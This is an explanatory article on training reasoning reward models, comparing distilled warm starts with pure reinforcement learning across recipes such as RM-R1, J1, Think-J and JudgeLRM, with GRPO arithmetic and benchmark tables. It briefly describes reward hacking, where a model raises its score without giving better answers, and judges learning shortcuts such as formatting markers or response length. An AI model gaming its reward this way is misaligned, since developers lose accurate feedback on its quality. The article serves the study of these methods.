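# Distilled warm start or reinforcement learning alone for training reasoning reward models

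## What is a reasoning reward model, and where can its training start?

A reasoning reward model is a language model that compares candidate answers to a prompt by writing an analysis of them and then naming the better one. Developers use its choice as a reward when training other language models, and to select among several answers from a finished model. Several research groups published such models in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length through math and coding problems. The groups all used reinforcement learning as the main training step but differed on what should come before it. Some first trained the model to imitate analyses written by a stronger model. Others skipped that step, or started from a model that already reasoned at length about other subjects.

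### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For some prompts, a few lines of code can do the scoring. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on training methods, Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where a program checks whether the answer is 77. He contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no answer key and is scored on clarity and completeness.

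Reward models fill that gap. A developer collects judgements about which answers people prefer, trains a model to predict them, and uses its predictions as the score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model in training can exploit the reward model's errors. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without giving better answers.

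The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. People or a stronger model can supply the label. A developer can also build pairs so that the better response is known in advance, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did for 22,000 pairs in *J1*. For 5,000 mathematics prompts, the rejected response was one that did not reach the known answer. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model wrote a distorted version of the user's request, and its answer to that version became the rejected response.

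A label gives the judging task a correct answer, even when the prompt itself has none. But labels can be misleading. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that in about 30% of one preference dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. They dropped that portion because a model could have learned to spot the marker and ignore the answers.

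The older design is the scalar reward model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes it as a language model whose layer for choosing the next word is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training widens the gap between the numbers for the preferred and rejected responses. The model gives no reasons for its number and uses about the same computation on easy and hard comparisons. Still, in a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters had the highest score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, at 95.1%. It scored only 70.9% on RM-Bench, which requires more reasoning.

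A generative reward model keeps the word-producing layer and writes its judgement as text. Any instruction-following model can do this on request, but Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning in such judgements as often superficial. A reasoning reward model, or judge for short, is a generative reward model trained to write a longer analysis, called the trace, before its verdict. The trace may set out a rubric (a list of criteria, sometimes with weights), work through the judge's own solution to the problem, or check each response against a reference answer. The verdict follows in a fixed format so that a program can read it. Most of these judges take two responses at a time. *Reward Reasoning Model* uses tournaments to rank more than two, and 32 candidates need 31 comparisons in a knockout or 496 in a full round robin.

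### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and distillation

A checkpoint is a model saved at some point in its training. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction checkpoint, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a base model that developers have tuned to follow requests. A reasoning checkpoint has had further training, usually on mathematics and code, that makes it write long chains of reasoning before it answers.

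Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to move a model from one such state to another. The developer supplies a prompt $x$ with a finished text $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each token of that text (a word or a piece of one) more probable given the tokens before it. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

During this supervised training, the model generates no outputs of its own and receives no reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several training methods as variants of one formula, in which every supervised example has a weight of 1, whatever its quality.

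For judges, distillation means supervised fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model, called the teacher. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. According to the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples and applied no reinforcement learning afterwards. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and similar material. Several judges start from these models.

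### The correctness reward and the group advantage

During reinforcement learning, the judge generates its own reasoning traces. The simplest reward, a correctness reward, depends only on whether the final verdict matches the preference label. Chen and colleagues and *Reward Reasoning Model* use +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while Whitehouse and colleagues use 1 and 0. Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, so Whitehouse and colleagues add a stricter variant that gives the reward only if the judge picks the right response in both orders.

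All three groups train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. For each preference pair, the current judge writes a group of $G$ traces, each with a verdict, and these earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes a trace's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, from the first criterion to the verdict. Older algorithms train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by using the group mean instead.

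The full objective also limits each update by clipping large changes in probability and penalising the judge's drift from a reference model. Chen and colleagues use the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning as that reference. Their starting point therefore generates the first traces and also constrains later ones, though only lightly, with a penalty coefficient of 0.001.

An example makes the formula concrete. Chen and colleagues sample seven traces per prompt. Suppose five end in the right verdict and two in the wrong one. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is 0.429 and the standard deviation 0.904. Each right trace gets (1 − 0.429) / 0.904, or about +0.63, and each wrong trace gets (−1 − 0.429) / 0.904, or about −1.58. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.714 and the standard deviation 0.452, and the advantages come out the same. Subtracting the mean removes any constant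 that all the rewards share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so the choice between the two schemes makes no difference to the advantages. (These figures divide by seven inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by six would give +0.59 and −1.46.)

More generally, if a share $p$ of the traces is right, each right trace gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the value of larger magnitude. If one trace in seven were right, it would get +2.45 and the other six would get −0.41 each.

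When all seven verdicts are right, or all seven wrong, every reward equals the mean and the pair contributes no learning signal from its rewards. Lambert lists the removal of such groups among the recipe choices of recent reasoning models. In mathematics, a weak model may fail a hard problem all seven times and so get no signal from it. But a guess between two responses is right half the time, so seven independent guesses would be all right or all wrong in only one group in 64. A weak judge therefore rarely lacks a signal, but much of that signal comes from lucky guesses. In the example above, a correct guess at the end of a worthless analysis earns the same +0.63 as a correct verdict based on a sound one.

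### Where reinforcement learning can begin

Builders of judges have four main starting points.

| Model at the outset | Fine-tuning on judging traces before reinforcement learning | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction checkpoint | None | Pure RL |
| Instruction checkpoint | Traces from a stronger teacher | Distilled warm start |
| Instruction checkpoint | The model's own traces, filtered by whether the verdict was right | Self-generated warm start |
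| Reasoning checkpoint | None | Pure RL from a reasoning checkpoint |

Whitehouse and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama instruction checkpoints. Chen and colleagues first gave Qwen instruction checkpoints a warm start by fine-tuning them on about 8,700 distilled traces. A self-generated warm start uses a technique that *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model answers many questions, and the developer discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest. When the task is judging, this filter checks only the verdict, so a poor analysis that reaches the correct verdict stays in the training data.

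Reinforcement learning from a reasoning checkpoint can depend on a teacher even when it appears not to. *Reward Reasoning Model* presents its framework as needing no explicit reasoning traces as training data, which is true of traces about judging. But every judge in that work began as an R1-Distill-Qwen model, which had already been trained to imitate R1's output. This gave it a general warm start, far larger than a judging one. Chen and colleagues compare their 8,700 examples with the 800,000 behind the R1-Distill models. The training would be free of a teacher only if the reasoning checkpoint owed its skill to reinforcement learning alone.

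Differences in base models also complicate comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, as the base of its 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, and Llama-3.1-8B, rather than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the base of its small Llama distillation. A judge built on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B therefore differs from one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in more than its exposure to R1's reasoning. If one scores higher, the warm start is only one possible explanation.

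### Two meanings of "cold start"

Two DeepSeek models from January 2025 are a precedent for the choice between these starts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to above 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of long reasoning examples to stabilize early training and make the output readable, then applied reinforcement learning.

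*DeepSeek-R1* also directly compares imitation with reinforcement learning on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a base model trained for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. This large gap is a reason to expect that a small judge would gain from a teacher. However, the models were solving problems rather than judging answers, and the distilled model had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the comparison does not test a warm start for a judge.

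"Cold start" can mean either fine-tuning before reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning. DeepSeek used the first meaning when it called the preliminary examples for R1 "cold-start data", and Lambert does the same. Chen and colleagues use the second meaning. Their "Cold Start RL" has no earlier fine-tuning on judging traces, and their "Warm Start RL" follows distillation. DeepSeek also used the second meaning in its own paper, where it explained that the extra examples were meant to avoid an unstable "cold start phase" when training begins from the base model. Readers have to check which meaning applies when they read that a cold start helped or hurt a judge.

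The terms "warm start" and "pure RL" avoid the clash, but R1-Zero's training was purer than that of any judge in the table because it began from a base model. An instruction checkpoint has already been fine-tuned on general requests, so pure RL leaves out only the fine-tuning on judging traces.

### The benchmarks

Papers on judges report results mainly on five benchmarks. Each benchmark contains prompts with better and worse responses and measures how often the judge prefers the better one.

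- *RewardBench* (2024) tests chat, safety and reasoning with about 3,000 pairs, and was one of the first benchmarks for reward models.
- *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content between two responses from the same strong model, and whether changes of style mislead it, in chat, code, mathematics and safety.
- RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 real-world scenarios, with choices among several responses as well as pairs.
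- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests agreement with about 10,200 human preferences from the voting site Chatbot Arena, and the ability to pick the correct response in about 12,700 further pairs.
- JudgeBench tests difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Whitehouse and colleagues count a JudgeBench pair as correct only when the judge picks the right response in both orders, so guessing at random each time scores 25%. Their JudgeBench figures therefore look low beside those from papers that show each pair once, where guessing scores 50%.

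## How does a distilled warm start work?

Chen and colleagues document each step of a distilled warm start, from the teacher's traces to reinforcement learning, for their RM-R1 judges, which have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other recipes keep the same order but use different teachers and fewer traces, from 707 to about 6,000. They also differ in how they treat traces that end in the wrong verdict, and this determines which comparisons the judge is trained to imitate.

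### Collecting the traces for RM-R1

Chen and colleagues assembled about 72,000 preference pairs. Two thirds involve mathematics, code or other reasoning, a quarter are chat, and the rest concern safety. They used about 8,700 pairs, or 12%, for the warm start and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged the 8,700 pairs and reached the wrong verdict on about 25% of them, mostly harder chat tasks. For those pairs, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the original prompt, Claude's failed trace and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new trace that ended in that answer. Roughly 2,200 of the traces therefore come from a model that was given the verdict in advance. These details come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes the process more loosely, with the teacher justifying the labelled answer for every pair.

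Chen and colleagues chose the order of the two teachers from qualitative observation, without a measured comparison. They found that Claude was good at easier tasks and attentive to safety, while o3 was better at hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

### A prompt with two routes

Following its prompt, the judge classifies each task as "reasoning" or "chat" before it compares the responses. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended or factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions and general requests for help.

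For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria, explains the weights, and compares the responses on each criterion. In both cases, it supports its evaluation with quotations or summaries of the responses.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response lists eleven symptoms without comment, and the other explains seven. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then marks down the longer list for including symptoms it classes as atypical and chooses the response with explanations.

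This split is used because correctness mostly decides a mathematics or coding comparison, so a rubric adds little there. On the reasoning route, though, a judge that solves the problem wrongly may reject a correct response.

### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning minimises the supervised loss from the previous section. The input $x$ is the judging prompt with its two responses, and the target text $y$ is a teacher's trace followed by the correct label. Every target token counts equally and the label is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the loss measures how well the model reproduces the teacher's written analysis.

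Chen and colleagues fine-tune the judge briefly, making one pass through the 8,700 examples in batches of 128, or about 68 updates. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge generates seven traces per pair, each up to 8,192 tokens long. A single pass over 64,000 pairs therefore yields about 448,000 traces, more than 50 times the number it imitated during fine-tuning. At this stage, the teacher's way of judging has only a weak influence, through the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model.

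Chen and colleagues tested whether the teachers' traces help more than the labels alone. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 pairs, once with the traces and once with only the correct verdict as the target.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Traces and verdicts, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
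| Traces and verdicts, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The traces made almost no difference on RewardBench but added 5.1 points on RMB, the benchmark with the widest range of everyday requests.

The warm start also changed the reward. Reinforcement learning recipes often include a format reward for putting output in the required layout. Chen and colleagues tried one and saw no significant difference in performance. They attribute this to the distilled models having already learned the layout. The correctness reward also penalises any trace without a readable verdict, because such a trace cannot match the label.

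That result does not hold for every warm start. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their judges on only 707 traces, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for bad formatting. When they removed this penalty, the RewardBench score of their 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 90.5 to 79.4, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge fell from 84.1 to 80.3. With so few traces, the judges may not have learned to produce the format reliably. The Qwen judge also had more to get right, because its reward covered a rating from 1 to 3 for the strength of the preference.

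### Which traces survive the filter

Most other recipes discard a teacher's wrong verdicts, but their tests for a usable trace vary greatly in strictness. One way to compare the tests is by how often a teacher that only guessed would pass.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) filtered traces loosely in *Think-RM*. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judged each of 10,000 pairs ten times. For each pair, they kept the longest trace that reached the right verdict, and they dropped the pair only if all ten traces were wrong. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs, about 6,000 in all. A teacher that guessed at random would get at least one verdict right on 1,023 pairs out of 1,024, so this filter does little to remove lucky traces.

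In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a story judge from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders. Its reasoning trace for a pair went into the fine-tuning data only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which would happen one time in four by random guessing. About 1,400 pairs passed, and the researchers used the rest for reinforcement learning.

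The strictest test comes from *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026). Its 4-billion-parameter judge writes criteria from the user's request alone, then uses the same criteria to score each response separately from 0 to 10. The teacher was Qwen3-Max, a much larger model from Alibaba. For each request, it wrote three sets of criteria and used each set to score the preferred and rejected responses three times each.

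Hu and colleagues kept a pair for fine-tuning only if, under every set of criteria, each score for the preferred response was higher than each score for the rejected one. With three sets and three scores per response, that makes 27 comparisons. A teacher that scored at random would pass under one set with probability $3!\,3!/6! = 1/20$ and under all three about once in 8,000 pairs, or less often if scores could tie. For each remaining pair, they took the set of criteria with the most stable scores and discarded the pair if even those scores varied too much. Otherwise, they chose the evaluation with the median score from that set. They also kept only one of the two responses, so that the pair could be reused in reinforcement learning without the judge having seen its label.

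This left about 2,200 examples from 12,000 pairs. For reinforcement learning, the preferred response had to win under only one of the three sets, which left about 5,700 pairs. Hu and colleagues report that their full filter works better than basic correctness checks, but the simpler version changed the data for both stages, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from filtering the warm-start data.

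Some groups also select pairs by how hard they are for the student, the model being trained. Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs, had the student judge each one three times, and kept the 1,496 on which it failed at least once. Removing similar instructions cut this to 870, and a final accuracy check left 707. Hu and colleagues likewise kept pairs that their small model judged correctly no more than 60% of the time. Pairs that pass both kinds of selection are hard for the student but easy for the teacher, so the student can learn the most from imitating the teacher on them.

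| Recipe | Teacher | Traces for fine-tuning | Treatment of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then o3 | 8,700 | o3 rewrites the trace with the answer given |
| Hong and colleagues | QwQ-32B | about 6,000 | Dropped, and the pair too if all ten are wrong |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | about 2,200 | Pair dropped, or kept for reinforcement learning if one set of criteria passes |
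| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 1,400 | Pair moved to reinforcement learning |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 707 | Pairs filtered for accuracy |

### Teacher, number and length

The table cannot show which choice is best, because the recipes also differ in base model, data and reward. Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. Huang and colleagues found that traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced a much better judge than traces from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company. Removing the traces also lowered performance substantially. R1's traces may differ from V3's in length and style as well as quality, so the experiment supports using R1 as the teacher but doesn't show why its traces work better.

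The same paper suggests that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the number of traces. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.8 on RewardBench before any training and 68.3 after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from a noisy set of Chatbot Arena conversations. It scored 75.4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from the cleaner Skywork preference data, 76.1 with 1,000 that the student had failed, and 76.5 with the 707 selected examples. The last three scores are too close to rank with confidence, but all are far above the result from noisy data.

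Evidence conflicts on how long the distilled text should be. R1 produces long reasoning and a short explanation that summarises it. Huang and colleagues suspected that most comparisons depend on one key factor, so they deleted the reasoning and trained on only the explanation. They then ran reinforcement learning from different starts, using the same Llama model and the HelpSteer2 preference data.

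| Warm start | RewardBench after GRPO | RewardBench after offline training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Full R1 traces | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Explanation only | 84.1 | 83.2 |

Offline training here means learning from a fixed set of good and bad traces prepared in advance. With GRPO, the judge performed worse with a warm start on the full traces than with no warm start. A distilled warm start can therefore hurt performance even when the teacher is strong.

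Hong and colleagues found that choosing the longest correct trace for each pair gave higher accuracy on every benchmark than choosing the shortest, but also longer outputs. They also trained a judge on only the explanation that QwQ gave after its reasoning, which resembles Huang and colleagues' shortened traces. Before any reinforcement learning, this judge scored 78.3 on RewardBench and 67.5 on RM-Bench, while the judge trained on the long reasoning scored 85.4 and 75.2. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, which resemble the training data, the judge trained on explanations scored higher, with 76.1 compared to 74.9.

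Both groups used a small Llama model, HelpSteer2 preferences and RewardBench, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from studying different things. But Hong and colleagues compared the explanation-only judge with the long-reasoning judge before reinforcement learning, whereas Huang and colleagues compared theirs afterwards. Hong and colleagues also trained on more examples, making five passes through about 6,000 long traces, while *Think-J* used 707 traces. A small model may need thousands of examples before it can handle long reasoning well, and a few hundred may teach it only to write at length. Testing this would require varying both the number and length of the traces in one experiment, with the teacher and the reinforcement learning fixed.

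### How much each stage adds

Several groups measured their judge after the warm start and again after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues averaged accuracy over RewardBench, its harder successor RewardBench 2, and RM-Bench. Their model's average rose from 72.8 to 76.5 with the warm start, then to 81.1 with reinforcement learning. They also had the judge write four different sets of criteria for a request and score the response under each. The variance of those scores fell from 1.42 to 0.89 after the warm start and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

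In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the warm start produced nearly all the improvement on some benchmarks. It raised their model's RM-Bench score from 63.8 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning then left the score almost unchanged, at 75.1, but cut the output from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. But on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 74.9 to 81.5. The warm start seems to have taught the model a general way to reason through comparisons, which reinforcement learning then fitted to the preferences in the dataset and made more concise.

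The storytelling judge shows how far a student can move beyond its teacher. Li and colleagues tested on 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters.

| Judge | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the teacher | 60.0% (no training) | n/a |

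With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fine-tuned judges are roughly level with Gemini. After reinforcement learning, the largest judge scores 8.3 points higher than Gemini. It can outperform its teacher because the reward comes from preference labels, and Gemini's traces supply only the starting style of analysis.

These gains don't show how much the warm start itself contributed, because reinforcement learning might have reached the same final score without it, or taken longer to get there. Only a run that starts reinforcement learning from the checkpoint before the warm start, like the one in *Think-J*, can test this.

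### Dropping wrong traces or rewriting them

When a teacher reaches the wrong verdict, the developer can drop the trace or have a model rewrite it given the correct answer. Dropping these traces keeps only analyses that reached the right verdict without help, but it skews the training data toward pairs that were easier for the teacher.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof of the consequence. Suppose a judge could rely on a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, and that this shortcut sometimes disagrees with sound judgement. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that survive the filter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate of disagreement among the survivors, $d$ the rate among the dropped examples, and $\delta$ the rate overall. Then

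$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(d - \varepsilon).$$

If the shortcut fails more often among the dropped examples, $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the shortcut looks more reliable in the filtered data than it is. Suppose three quarters of the examples are kept, and the shortcut fails on 5% of these and 25% of the rest. It then fails on 10% of all examples, twice the rate in the fine-tuning data. The assumption is plausible for judges, since a teacher that relies on length will misjudge exactly the pairs where length is misleading. Chen and colleagues use the proof to argue for following imitation with reinforcement learning, but it fits recipes that drop traces better than their own, which rewrites the failed traces and keeps the pairs.

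Some of the dropped pairs may have been worth removing, however. If QwQ had guessed at random, Hong and colleagues would have lost about ten of their 10,000 pairs, but they lost about 4,000. This suggests that QwQ consistently disagreed with many of the human labels. Some of those pairs will be hard comparisons that QwQ got wrong, and others will have labels that are careless or a matter of taste, but the filter drops both kinds.

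Rewriting keeps the hard pairs, but the teacher starts from a fixed verdict and writes an analysis to support it, whereas in an ordinary trace the analysis comes first and produces the verdict. The student then learns to write such analyses without the information that guided the teacher.

Giving a model the answer before it writes its reasoning matters more for some tasks than others. If a strong model is told that a mathematical solution is wrong, it can often find the faulty step, and the resulting trace contains a real check that the student can learn to perform. Comparing two chat answers offers no such check, because many reasons could support either side and a model that knows the answer can pick the ones that fit. Claude's failures on the RM-R1 data were mainly in harder chat tasks, so most of o3's rewriting was on the tasks where it was most likely to produce reasons chosen to fit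 the answer. When a label was wrong, o3 had to argue for the wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that traces written with the answer known can still be useful. They trained a second model, called a critic, to write a trace for any verdict it was given. The critic wrote a trace for the wrong verdict as a bad example when the judge was right, and one for the right verdict as a good example when the judge was wrong. After offline training on these pairs, the Llama judge scored 83.2 on RewardBench, compared with 81.2 when the examples came from ordinary sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the scores were 83.3 and 81.7.

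Imitation alone did much worse. Fine-tuning only on the correct traces from this data gave 74.8 for Llama and 79.8 for Qwen, slightly below the 76.5 and 80.0 from the 707 original traces. So the critic's work helped the judge only when it could contrast good traces with bad ones. RM-R1's warm start also imitates rewritten traces, but they come from o3, a far stronger writer than a small critic trained on 707 examples, and reinforcement learning follows. Chen and colleagues' ablations do not compare rewriting traces with dropping them, so the effect of o3's 2,200 traces remains unmeasured.

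Li and colleagues avoid both problems by moving the failed pairs to reinforcement learning. That stage needs only a label, so the hard pairs stay in the training data and nobody has to invent an analysis for them. The judge must work out for itself how to reach the right verdict. However, doubtful labels stay too, and they now determine the reward directly. Li and colleagues also added pairs on which several strong models all agreed, so their results don't isolate the effect of the failed pairs.

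## How do judges learn from reinforcement learning alone?

In pure RL, the judge learns only from its own reasoning traces, with none from a teacher to copy. The best-documented example is J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta released in May 2025. They presented a newer version at ICLR 2026. Two of the J1 judges start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The newer version also includes judges built on Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length.

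### Training pairs with a known answer

J1 needs no human labels, because the rejected response in each pair either fails to match the known answer or answers a distorted version of the user's request. Whitehouse and colleagues tell the language model to keep the distorted request close to the original and to answer the distorted request well.

One pair starts from a puzzle about three objects in a line. The table is to the right of the bag and to the left of the box, but the bag is to the right of the box. The preferred response correctly concludes that this is impossible. In the altered puzzle, the box is between the bag and the table, which is possible. A correct, well-written answer to the altered puzzle is still a bad answer to the original, so the judge can't rely on fluency to tell the two apart.

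The chat pairs therefore train the judge to notice one kind of fault, a response that answers a slightly different request. The method does not target comparisons where both responses do what the user wanted and people just prefer one.

### A prompt in place of a teacher

GRPO can only reinforce traces that the model already sometimes writes. A distilled warm start makes useful analyses more common before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model to imitate a teacher. J1 instead relies on a seed prompt, a fixed set of instructions that accompanies every pair of responses. Under these instructions, the model should state its criteria, compare the responses in detail and, "when helpful", write a reference answer. It should not favour a response for its position, length or assistant name, and it must give its verdict in a fixed format.

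Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter judge using a second prompt, with instructions to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. The judge averaged 61.8 over five benchmarks with the first prompt and 62.1 with the second, so the exact wording seems to matter little. But both prompts describe a method of judging, so the comparison does not show how well the judge would do if the prompt only asked for a verdict.

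Changes to the reward had slightly larger effects. The average fell by 1.4 points to 60.4 when wrong verdicts earned a negative reward, and to 61.0 with an added format reward. The first drop is odd because GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of +1 and −1 as from 1 and 0. Unless the reward took more than two values, that drop must come from chance differences between training runs, and any difference of that size between J1 variants is too small to interpret.

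### What appears in the traces

J1's reasoning traces settle at around 500 tokens during training. Hong and colleagues' judge, which was first trained to imitate the long reasoning of QwQ-32B, still produced about 1,800 tokens after reinforcement learning, so J1 takes much less compute to run.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learns to set out criteria, write its own reference answers, re-check its first impressions and point out errors in the weaker response. In one example, two responses add up the sums of all two-number subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. The judge first solves the problem itself, reasoning that each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 105. It then confirms that one response reaches 105 and finds the faulty addition in the other.

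It is less clear how much of this behavior came from reinforcement learning. The seed prompt in the paper already asks for criteria and reference answers, so the model would probably write some even before training. A conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues prints a shorter prompt without that instruction, perhaps to save space. Re-checking is better evidence, since the prompt never mentions it. However, the printed examples open with "Okay, let's see", and one includes "But wait" partway through. Such phrases are common in models already trained to reason, and the captions do not identify which J1 judge wrote the traces. If it was the one built on Qwen3-32B, the model may already have re-checked its work before J1 training.

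### J1 before and after training

The gains over the starting models are large for Llama and smaller for Qwen.

| Starting model | | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | before | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 55.6 |
| | after | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | before | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| | after | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
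| Qwen3-32B | before | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 66.5 |
| | after | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

After training, the small Llama model matched the untrained 70-billion-parameter one on RewardBench. This benchmark slightly overstates J1's performance, because Whitehouse and colleagues used it to choose which version of each judge to keep. On JudgeBench, which they didn't use for this selection, the trained small judge still scored 6.6 points below the untrained large model. The Qwen judge's gain on JudgeBench was about two of the 350 pairs.

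The PPE column combines a test on pairs with a correct answer and a test of agreement with human preferences, and the judges improved mainly on the first. The 70-billion-parameter judge rose from 65.7 to 72.9 on that test, but its combined score rose by only 3.8 points, so its agreement with human preferences must have stayed at about 66%. By the same arithmetic, human agreement barely changed for the Qwen judge and rose by about 4 points for the small Llama judge. This fits the way the training pairs were made, since they train a judge to find errors. A large model seems to learn little from them about what people like.

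The pairs with a correct answer also show where RL alone works poorly for small judges. These pairs come from five benchmarks, and random guessing would score 50% on each.

| Source of the pairs | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 62.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
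| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 50.1 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 52.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 |

After training, the small judge still performs close to chance on science, programs and explicit instructions. It gains more on exam questions and on mathematics, where J1's training prompts come from the same source as the test. The large judge improved in all five categories. One possible reason is that a correctness reward can teach a model to use its knowledge when judging, but a model that cannot tell whether a physics answer is right has little relevant knowledge to use and gets most of its reward from lucky guesses.

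### JudgeLRM and the effect of the reward

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RM-R1, tried RL alone on still smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained for one pass over the 100,000 examples of the JudgeLM dataset, in which GPT-4 had scored two responses to each question from 1 to 10. The judge sees only the question and the responses, writes its reasoning, and scores each response.

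The judge earns 2 reward points for ranking the responses as GPT-4 did and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can earn up to 1 more point for matching GPT-4's scores, 0.2 for a gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 1 for correct formatting. So GPT-4 strongly influences what the judge learns, even though there are no teacher traces.

For comparison, Chen, Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on the same dataset without reinforcement learning. They tested all the models on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons labeled by humans. The table shows how often each model agreed with those labels and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

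| Model | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| Pure RL | 77.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| Pure RL | 78.3 | 75.1 |
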